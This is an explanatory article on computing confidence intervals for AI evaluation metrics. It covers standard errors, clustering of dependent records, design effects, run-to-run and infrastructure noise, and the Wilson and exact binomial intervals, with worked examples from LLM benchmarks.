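# Confidence intervals for model evaluation metrics on large-scale data

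## What an evaluation score estimates and what an interval says about it

An evaluation metric is a number that summarises how well a predictive model performs on a set of data. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Another is AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a model predicts and the observed frequencies. Companies and researchers use these metrics to choose between models, including old and new versions of the same model. A single metric can be computed from millions or billions of records spread across many machines. A record is one scored item, such as a question with its graded answer or a prediction with its outcome.

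Even a very large evaluation dataset is a sample, so a different week of traffic or a different set of test questions would have produced a somewhat different score. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample that shows how far the score might be from the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give.

### The quantity behind the score

Suppose a language model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90%, but they matter mainly as a sample of the much larger set of questions that people might have put to the model. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls this larger set the "question universe" and treats the average score over it as the real object of interest. The test score is an estimate of that average, and it depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test.

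*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one pass through the test gives its benchmark accuracy exactly. If its answers vary from run to run, the estimate is uncertain, and repeated runs reduce that uncertainty. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain because the test includes only some of the possible questions, and only adding questions reduces this part of the uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science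 problems, without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. People who publish a score usually want it to apply to new questions, so generalized accuracy is the usual target.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would show if someone repeated the evaluation many times on fresh samples of the same size. Nobody does repeat it many times, but for an average a single sample is enough to work the figure out. Take accuracy. Score each record 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the true share of right answers in the population. A single score then has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

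$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, the analyst substitutes the observed accuracy. For scores that can take values other than 0 and 1, the standard error is the standard deviation of the record scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Both formulas require independent records. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, so treating questions about the same passage as independent makes the standard error too small.

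Averages of many independent records follow an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution, a result known as the central limit theorem. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a model with 90% accuracy on independent records, the formula gives these widths:

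| Records | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | ±5.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | ±0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | ±0.06 |

Precision grows only with the square root of the number of records, so halving the width of the interval requires four times the data.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is a property of the procedure that produces the interval. Suppose a hundred teams each draw 1,000 fresh questions from the same population and test the same model, whose true accuracy is exactly 90%. One team measures 91.2% and reports an interval from 89.4% to 93.0%, which contains the true value. Another measures 92.1% and reports 90.4% to 93.8%, which does not. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value, and if the method works as stated, about 95 of the hundred will.

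The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, not the chance that a particular published interval does. The unlucky team's interval runs from 90.4% to 93.8% and misses the true accuracy, which is fixed at 90%. The team knows only that its method succeeds for about 95 teams in 100, and it cannot tell whether it is one of the others. Giving a probability that the truth lies in one particular range requires a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an explicit assumption about how plausible each value was before the data came in.

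Ian Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* accepts this distinction in a footnote but considers it largely irrelevant to practical decisions, because the two kinds of interval are typically almost the same on large datasets. That is fair for one score on a lot of data, but less so when the reader already has reason to doubt the score, for instance because a subset of 100 records shows an accuracy far above that of every similar subset, since the confidence interval formula does not use that knowledge.

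Analysts can check coverage by fixing a true value, simulating many samples from it and counting how often the interval contains it. With 100 records and a true accuracy of 90%, the formula above produces intervals that contain the true value about 93% of the time, not the stated 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that methods based on the central limit theorem are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but inadequate for much smaller ones. The aim is the narrowest interval that still has the stated coverage, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some methods give tighter intervals that are inaccurate.

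### Why a billion records do not settle the matter

The ±0.06-point interval from a million records may be narrow enough for some purposes, but a team hoping to confirm a gain of 0.05 points in accuracy will struggle with it. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would take about 35 million records. Chamandy, Muralidharan and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Uncertainty for Massive Data Streams*, worked at Google with samples of a billion units and more, and they still needed uncertainty calculations, partly because the effects people look for at that scale are tiny. They planted a relative improvement of half of one percent when they tested their methods.

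Heavy tails can be a bigger problem. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, extreme values account for much of the total. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because each record can score only 0 or 1, but money and waiting times do. For example, if one in 10,000 of a million users spends $1,000 and the rest spend nothing, the average is 10 cents per user and the standard deviation is about $10. Dividing by the square root of a million gives a standard error of one cent, so the 95% interval is 10 cents plus or minus 2. That is a margin of 20% even with a million users, because the estimate in effect depends on the hundred or so who spent anything.

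Intervals are wider for slices, the subsets that analysts score separately. The running example in the Google paper is the click-through rate of search ads for the 10,000 largest advertisers in each of 100 countries, which makes a million combinations. A billion displayed ads spread evenly over them would leave 1,000 per combination. If 2% of displays lead to a click, the interval for one combination is 2% ± 0.9 points, too wide to tell a good advertiser from a mediocre one. Real traffic is uneven, so many combinations would have far less data. Similarly, if a million-record accuracy evaluation is cut into slices of 100, each slice has an interval of about ±5.9 points, a hundred times as wide as the interval for the whole.

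### How often evaluations show any uncertainty

Most published evaluations give the score alone. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded, but the error would have to be very large for the practice to be common. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75% of results in fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools had no measure of variability. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), an analysis of 347 publications, describes a widespread practice of printing the highest average in bold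 without a standard deviation or confidence interval.

Software explains part of this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that almost none of the tools for small-scale AI evaluation quantify uncertainty. The industry products Weave and promptfoo did not, and Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars.

Official guidance on reporting uncertainty is ahead of practice. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, advises evaluators to report uncertainty and potential sources of error. Conference checklists now require authors to declare whether their results come with error bars. Authors should also explain how they calculated each bar and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. They may still answer no, however, and *UGG* (2026), a paper on a generative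 geometry model, does so and reports benchmark scores on several datasets without error bars.

Without intervals, disagreements between reported scores are hard to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 181 groups of scores that different organisations had reported for the same model and metric. In 51.9% of the groups, the scores diverged beyond a fixed 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for how much of the gap sampling noise could explain.

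### Error bars that mislead

Where error bars do appear, readers often cannot tell what they represent. Arawjo points out in his essay on error bars that Scale AI printed a "±" without explanation, and that Anthropic said its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems but did not specify whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was the one exception he came across, with clearly labelled 95% intervals. In the million-record example, a bare "±" could refer to the standard deviation of the individual scores (30 points), the standard error (0.03) or the half-width of the 95% interval (0.06).

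The most common error bar extends one standard error either side of the score. It contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat it as almost certain to do so, and to take two bars that do not overlap as proof of a real difference. If two equally good models are tested on separate samples of the same size, sampling noise alone will keep their one-standard-error bars from overlapping about 16% of the time. For 95% intervals, the figure is about 0.6%.

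Arawjo therefore recommends defaulting to 95% intervals, which are roughly twice as wide. But two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant, so a reader who wants to know whether one model beats another needs an interval for the difference itself.

### What no such interval covers

A confidence interval of this kind measures how much the score would vary across fresh samples from the same population, scored in the same way. It does not account for errors that all those samples would share.

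The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are a random draw from the population of interest, so the standard error does not reveal an unrepresentative sample. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% took their questions exclusively from datasets that happened to be at hand and another 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam would not predict its performance on larger numbers.

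Wrong labels have the same effect, and large samples make it worse. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time and the grader accepts one wrong answer in six. Measured accuracy then settles at 90%. With 100 records, the interval of about ±5.9 points will usually still contain the true 88%. With a million records, it runs from about 89.94% to 90.06% and will practically never contain it. As the data grow, the interval narrows around the wrong value and its coverage falls towards zero.

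Many evaluators now use a language model as the grader, which makes such errors likely. Arawjo gave an example using a real model judge that had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters. Statistical tests on the judge's raw scores still produced a highly significant finding that was false.

The population can also change after the evaluation. A team that tests a spam filter on March's mail gets an interval for the filter's accuracy on mail like March's. If spammers change their tactics in April, accuracy may fall well below that interval, even though the March calculation was correct. The team will find out only by labelling and scoring newer mail.

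## Choosing which records count as independent

The standard error formulas require independent records, so before calculating anything the analyst has to choose the independent unit. This is whatever was sampled separately from the population, such as a user, a document or a question template. One unit may contribute many records. Every method for building an interval depends on this choice, because formulas use the number of units and resampling methods draw units at random. If the analyst counts 50 records from one user as 50 units, both kinds of method give an interval that is too narrow.

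### What varies from one evaluation to the next

If a team repeated an evaluation from scratch, at least four things could change. The team would draw different questions or users, which causes sampling noise. The model might answer the same question differently, which causes answer noise. The evaluation would also run on a different day, and possibly on different hardware or software.

Answer noise alone can be large. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The score's standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's answers.

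The time of the test can matter too. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. Scores averaged 0.63 out of 1 with no long-term trend, but they rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages and spanned 0.14 from peak to trough. That swing is large, but it comes from one problem, and a test with many problems might average some of it away. *GardenBench* (2026) ran the same tasks every day and found small day-to-day fluctuations without a trend for every model, but answer noise alone could produce that pattern.

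The date of a test run can also accidentally change the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that test runs spanning two calendar days gave the model different text on each day. The resulting disagreements looked like differences between GPUs and affected up to 37.6% of prompts.

The largest recent measurements concern hardware and software. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory, which made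 the test easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used the same calibration method and gives every task an eight-hour limit.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, while keeping the model's weights, the prompts and the hardware the same. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama. Much of the gap came from Ollama's default settings, which users can change, such as a penalty on repeated words. Smaller differences remained after the researchers aligned the settings.

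In both of those cases, twelve repeated runs gave the same score to two decimal places, so an error bar based on them would have had zero width despite a gap of 16.6 points. A test on one engine is a sample of one engine, however much data it produces, and cannot show how much the others would differ. Pape and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the variation within an engine separately from the differences between engines. In practice, researchers can fix the engine and the resource limits, report both with the score, and rerun the test on a second set-up if the budget allows.

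### Splitting the variance into sampling noise and answer noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the first two sources of variation. Let $x_i$ be the average score that a model would get on question $i$ over unlimited attempts, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of its score from one attempt to the next. For a score $s$ on a randomly drawn question with one attempt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(x)}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}_{\text{answer noise}}$$

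The first term is large when some questions are much harder than others. The second is large when the model often gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If the test has $n$ independent questions and the model answers each one $K$ times, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}$$

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance among answers to the same question is 1/6. With 1,000 questions and one answer each, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. Four answers per question reduce it to 1.12, and unlimited answers to 0.91. Using 2,000 questions with one answer each also gives 1.12, with half as many answers in total as 1,000 questions with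 four.

The analyst averages the $K$ answers to each question and calculates the standard error from the $n$ question averages. This accounts for both kinds of noise, unlike counting every answer as a separate record. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each model 30 times on each of 225 scenarios, for 6,750 runs per model. The runs used temperature 0, and those for the same scenario barely differed, so treating them as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$.

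Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably reduce the total variance. It turns a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, and a 40% question into one that it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, with true-or-false questions, this removes the answer variance but triples the sampling variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single answer at the ordinary temperature.

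Noise from sampling questions can be ignored only when the target is benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on that fixed set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. When the target is generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions, an error bar that reflects only repeated runs is too narrow. The larger source of noise depends on the comparison, but Wang finds that it is usually variation in a model's answers when two models answer the same questions.

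### How to calculate a standard error for grouped records

When records come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the clustered standard error allows for the similarity within each group. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from every record's score.
2. Add up these deviations within each group.
3. Square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of records.

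With $\bar{s}$ as the average score and $g$ as the group, this is

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

A reading test has 100 passages with ten questions each. A model gets all ten questions right on 90 passages and all ten wrong on the other 10, so its accuracy is 90%. The naive formula, which treats the 1,000 questions as independent, gives a standard error of 0.95 points. The clustered formula first sums the deviations from the mean accuracy within each passage, which gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 for each of the 90 good passages and 10 × (−0.9) = −9 for each of the 10 bad ones. The squares of these sums add up to 90 + 810 = 900, whose square root is 30, and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 3.0 points. This is the same as for 100 independent questions, because the other nine questions on each passage add no information.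 If the wrong answers had fallen at random across the passages, the clustered standard error would have been close to 0.95 points.

This works on very large datasets because step 2 needs only the record count and the sum of scores for each group. Machines can reduce billions of records to one row per user before calculating the standard error.

### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Suppose that every group has $m$ records, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two records in a group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a group's total is then $m\sigma^2$ from the records themselves plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Independent records would give only $m\sigma^2$, so

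$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would give the same precision. For a million records from 20,000 users with 50 records each and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the equivalent number of independent records is about 290,000. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±0.06 to ±0.11 percentage points.

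Collecting more records from the same users helps less and less. For 20,000 users with $\rho = 0.05$:

| Records per user | Total records | Equivalent independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 138,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 290,000 |
| 500 | 10,000,000 | 385,000 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 400,000 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of users divided by $\rho$. This limit is low when the records in a group are near-copies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated verdicts on the same item, which made ten verdicts equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

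When users contribute unequally, a few heavy users can raise the design effect above what the average group size suggests. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 users produce half of the million records, at 2,500 each. Under the same model, $m$ becomes the average group size taken over records instead of users, which is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of records. Here that is about 1,260, although the plain average is still 50. The design effect rises to about 64, so the million records are equivalent to only about 15,600 independent ones. The clustered standard error needs no adjustment because it uses each group's actual total.

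### How much grouping matters in real tests

Miller calculated both standard errors from Anthropic models' scores on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
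| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one. DROP's is about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage and loses little information to clustering.

Confidence intervals are especially likely to be too narrow when a program generates test questions from a short list of originals and each question is counted as independent. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 multiple-choice questions on machine maintenance, built from 118 rules that engineers had written. Treating the rules rather than the questions as independent made the intervals 3.2 times as wide and raised the p-value for the difference between the two best models from 0.15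 to 0.51.

Grouping can also make no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Prompts rarely recur there, and allowing for correlation within a prompt left the standard errors unchanged (median ratio 1.000). However, grouping by prompt would not detect correlation between votes by the same person.

### Qiu's test of ten templates against a hundred

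Miller's figures show how much the two formulas differ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the intervals against a known score. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on 250 templates with 20 variants each and treated its score on this whole pool as the true score. Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems each, changing only the number of templates and keeping the mix of difficulty fixed.

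The table shows the standard deviation of the score across those draws and the coverage of two kinds of 95% interval. The naive interval treats the problems as independent. The other uses a bootstrap that randomly resamples whole templates and recomputes the score on each resample to estimate its spread.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
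|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

All four designs use 100 problems, and the naive interval is about 13.5 points wide in each. With ten templates, the score varies more than three times as much as with a hundred, and the naive interval misses the true score about half the time. The correlation between variants of a template is about 0.74, so increasing the variants per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. With a hundred templates, coverage exceeds 95% because the draws use up much of a limited pool and the score therefore varies less than the naive formula implies.

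Templates are the right unit to resample, but ten are too few for a reliable interval. The ten in the sample may happen to be unusually alike, and resampling them gives no information about how different the others are.

Qiu repeated the exercise with the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Tasks from one repository are much less alike than variants of a template, with a correlation of about 0.04, so concentrating the sample in a few repositories reduces precision less. With 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points when Qiu drew tasks at random and 9.0 points when they came from two repositories. Coverage of the naive interval fell from 95% for random tasks to 83% for a single repository. Resampling repositories gave lower coverage than the naive interval, which ignores them. It covered 91% of the time with eight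 repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, since resampling one repository always returns the same tasks.

Qiu corrected the intervals by estimating $\rho$ from a pilot, a separate set of results, and multiplying the naive standard error by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten variants each, the factor is $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} \approx 2.8$, which raises a naive standard error of 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On the concentrated designs, this correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench.

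The pilot for GSM-Symbolic covered 15 original questions, and smaller pilots gave less reliable estimates. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough, and results from three were nearly as good, so no new pilot runs were needed. The pilot must not share sources with the evaluation it corrects. Qiu's first attempt put easy and hard versions of the same original question on both sides of the split, which made one of the corrections look better than it was.

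Widening the interval worked for the average success rate of a single attempt, but for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage reached only 76% with ten templates. The GSM-Symbolic results also come from a single small model, and $\rho$ varied considerably between systems on SWE-bench, so a value of $\rho$ from one model may not suit another. Widening the interval also does not correct bias. Drawing repositories with equal probability over-represents the small ones, which shifted the average SWE-bench score by 3 to 4 points.

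### Picking the unit when several are plausible

Each request in a live product's logs belongs to a session, which belongs to a user, and also falls on a particular day, so there are several candidates for the independent unit. Economists have long argued over how to choose in such cases, because mistakes in either direction cause problems. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to the practice, explains that too fine a unit produces false positives, and that the problem gets worse as records accumulate while the number of groups stays the same. Too coarse a unit makes intervals needlessly wide, and can also make them unreliable when there are few groups.

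Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how the sample was produced. Clustering is right if the sampling first drew groups from a larger set and then drew records within them, or if an experiment assigned treatments to whole groups. They therefore reject the common rule of choosing the coarsest unit available. In one of their simulations, they drew 1% of a population of 10 million completely at random, and the sample included all 100 of the population's groups. Clustering by group made the standard error of a treatment effect 25 times as large, even though the unclustered one was correct. They conclude that the data alone cannot show whether to cluster.

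MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, do use the data to choose the unit. Their test compares the variance estimates from a finer and a coarser unit, and a sequence of such tests can cover several levels. An analyst can combine the two approaches by first using the sampling design to decide which units are candidates, then using the data to check whether the choice among them matters. For an evaluation, this gives the following procedure.

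1. **Say what a repeat of the evaluation would draw afresh.** A company that wants to know how its chatbot will do with future customers would draw new users, so the user is a candidate. Anthropic's advice to cluster on "the unit of randomization" comes to the same thing.
2. **Set aside groups that a repeat would keep.** MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, has 14 subjects, and a new edition would presumably have the same 14. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless treats them as sampled groups and finds a median design effect of 1.88 when comparing models, from a correlation of only 0.001 and about 859 questions per subject. If the subjects are fixed, the better approach is to keep their shares fixed too. Qiu's experiment on 500 mathematics problems supports this. Naive intervals covered 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed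 from draw to draw, and 99% when it stayed the same.
3. **Among nested units, start with the coarsest one that a repeat would draw afresh.** Sessions sit inside users, and a new sample of users brings new sessions with it, so the user is the safer choice.
4. **Calculate the standard error with each candidate.** Suppose that each of the 20,000 users has ten sessions of five requests. Requests in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, and requests from different sessions of the same user have one of 0.037. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.030 points by request, 0.040 by session and 0.056 by user. The session misses part of the correlation, so the user it is. If the last two figures had been equal, either unit would have done.
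5. **Check for units that cut across the others.** Days do not nest within users, because one user may appear on many days. Two-way clustering handles this by adding the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by day and subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of user and day, which the first two both include.
6. **Count the groups.** *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) collects rules of thumb that call for about 30 to 40 groups, or perhaps 20 if they are equal in size, and more if they are not.

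Days often fail the last check. Suppose the million requests cover 14 days, and a factor that affects all users at once, such as server load, makes the true daily accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This variation adds a standard error of 0.5/√14, or about 0.13 points, more than twice the 0.056 from users. Collecting a hundred times as many requests over the same 14 days would not reduce this error. Fourteen days are also too few to estimate the error well, so the team should use daily scores from earlier months, much as Qiu used earlier systems' results.

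When nobody has recorded the groups, they have to be inferred from the data. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this by clustering prompts with similar embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. Clustering can find near-duplicates that would otherwise count as independent, but it may also group prompts that merely share a topic, so someone needs to check whether the inferred groups are units that a new sample would replace. It is easier to store the user, document or template identifier with every record when the data come in.

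## Intervals from a formula for accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Once the analyst has chosen the independent unit, a formula is enough to compute confidence intervals for accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (a single score that combines precision and recall) and AUC. Each formula takes one pass over the data, plus a sort for AUC. Each also fails in particular circumstances, which can arise even in a large dataset because an interval often depends on the number of errors or positive cases rather than the number of records.

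### The normal interval for accuracy

Suppose a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent questions right, and its true accuracy is $p$. By the central limit theorem, the quantity

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The unknown $p$ appears twice, once in the numerator and once under the root. The usual 95% interval, which statisticians call the normal or Wald interval, replaces the $p$ under the root with the observed $\hat p$, sets $z$ to ±1.96 and solves for the other one:

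$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The substitution under the root is the formula's weak point. If a model answers all 20 of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, although 20 questions cannot show that a model never makes mistakes. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a LangChain benchmark that tests tool use with 20 questions.

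The interval can also cover the true value too rarely even when it looks normal. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage and found that it jumps as the sample size or the true value changes. With 100 records, a nominal 95% interval covers the true share 95.2% of the time if that share is 10.6%, but 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. If the true share is 0.5%, which could be the error rate of a very good model, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 records and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

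The drop happens because the number of errors is always a whole number. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% makes exactly one error in about 15% of such tests. With one error, the interval's upper limit is 0.5006% for 591 records and 0.4997% for 592, so one extra record makes the interval exclude the true rate in all of those tests.

Many textbooks allow the normal interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues prove that neither rule is enough, because coverage can fall to 87.5% under the first and 92.6% under the second, however many records there are. The normal interval can therefore be unreliable even on a million records if only ten of them are errors.

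### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed an interval in 1927 that avoids the substitution. It leaves the unknown $p$ in both places and looks for the values of $p$ at which $z$ is exactly ±1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation,

$$(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac12 z^2\pm z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}$$

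The centre of the interval is the accuracy the model would have with about 1.92 more right answers and 1.92 more wrong ones, so it lies slightly closer to 50% than the observed score. The term $\tfrac14 z^2$ under the root keeps the width above zero. For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from $20/(20+3.84) = 83.9\%$ to 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. The 95% interval contains every value of $p$ for which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of at least 2.5%, and so does a count at least as low. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the lower end is the accuracy at which that would happen 2.5% of the time, so $p^{20} = 0.025$ and $p$ is 83.2%. Coverage is at least 95% for every sample size and every true accuracy, but it is often much higher, so the intervals are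 wider than necessary.

The Beta interval is a Bayesian credible interval. It assumes, before any data are seen, that every accuracy between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the true accuracy has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The Jeffreys interval is the same except that it adds one half to each count instead of one.

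The table compares the four intervals.

| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 83.9–99.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 76.9–103.1% | 69.9–97.2% | 68.3–98.8% | 69.6–97.0% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1–95.9% | 82.6–94.5% | 82.4–95.1% | 82.5–94.4% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89.4–90.6% | 89.4–90.6% | 89.4–90.6% | 89.4–90.6% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval because it performs similarly and is the simplest of the three. It adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the normal formula. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) shows that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, which have better coverage than the normal interval,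 are also shorter on average unless the true share is near 0 or 1.

### When the normal formula is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was further off on smaller datasets. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at every size.

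A 2.5-point shortfall in coverage corresponds to using a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96, so the normal intervals for 100 questions are roughly a tenth too narrow. The error is modest on average, but the interval is badly wrong when a model scores 98% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in related groups. With so few questions, the normal interval had coverage below the stated level even with a clustered standard error, and only a Bayesian model of the groups reached that level.

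Miller is less cautious about the normal formula. He argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with finite variance and many questions, and he recommends using it to compute standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula usually works when its assumptions hold. But they object that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, because that depends on the model's accuracy, and that the alternatives are just as easy to apply.

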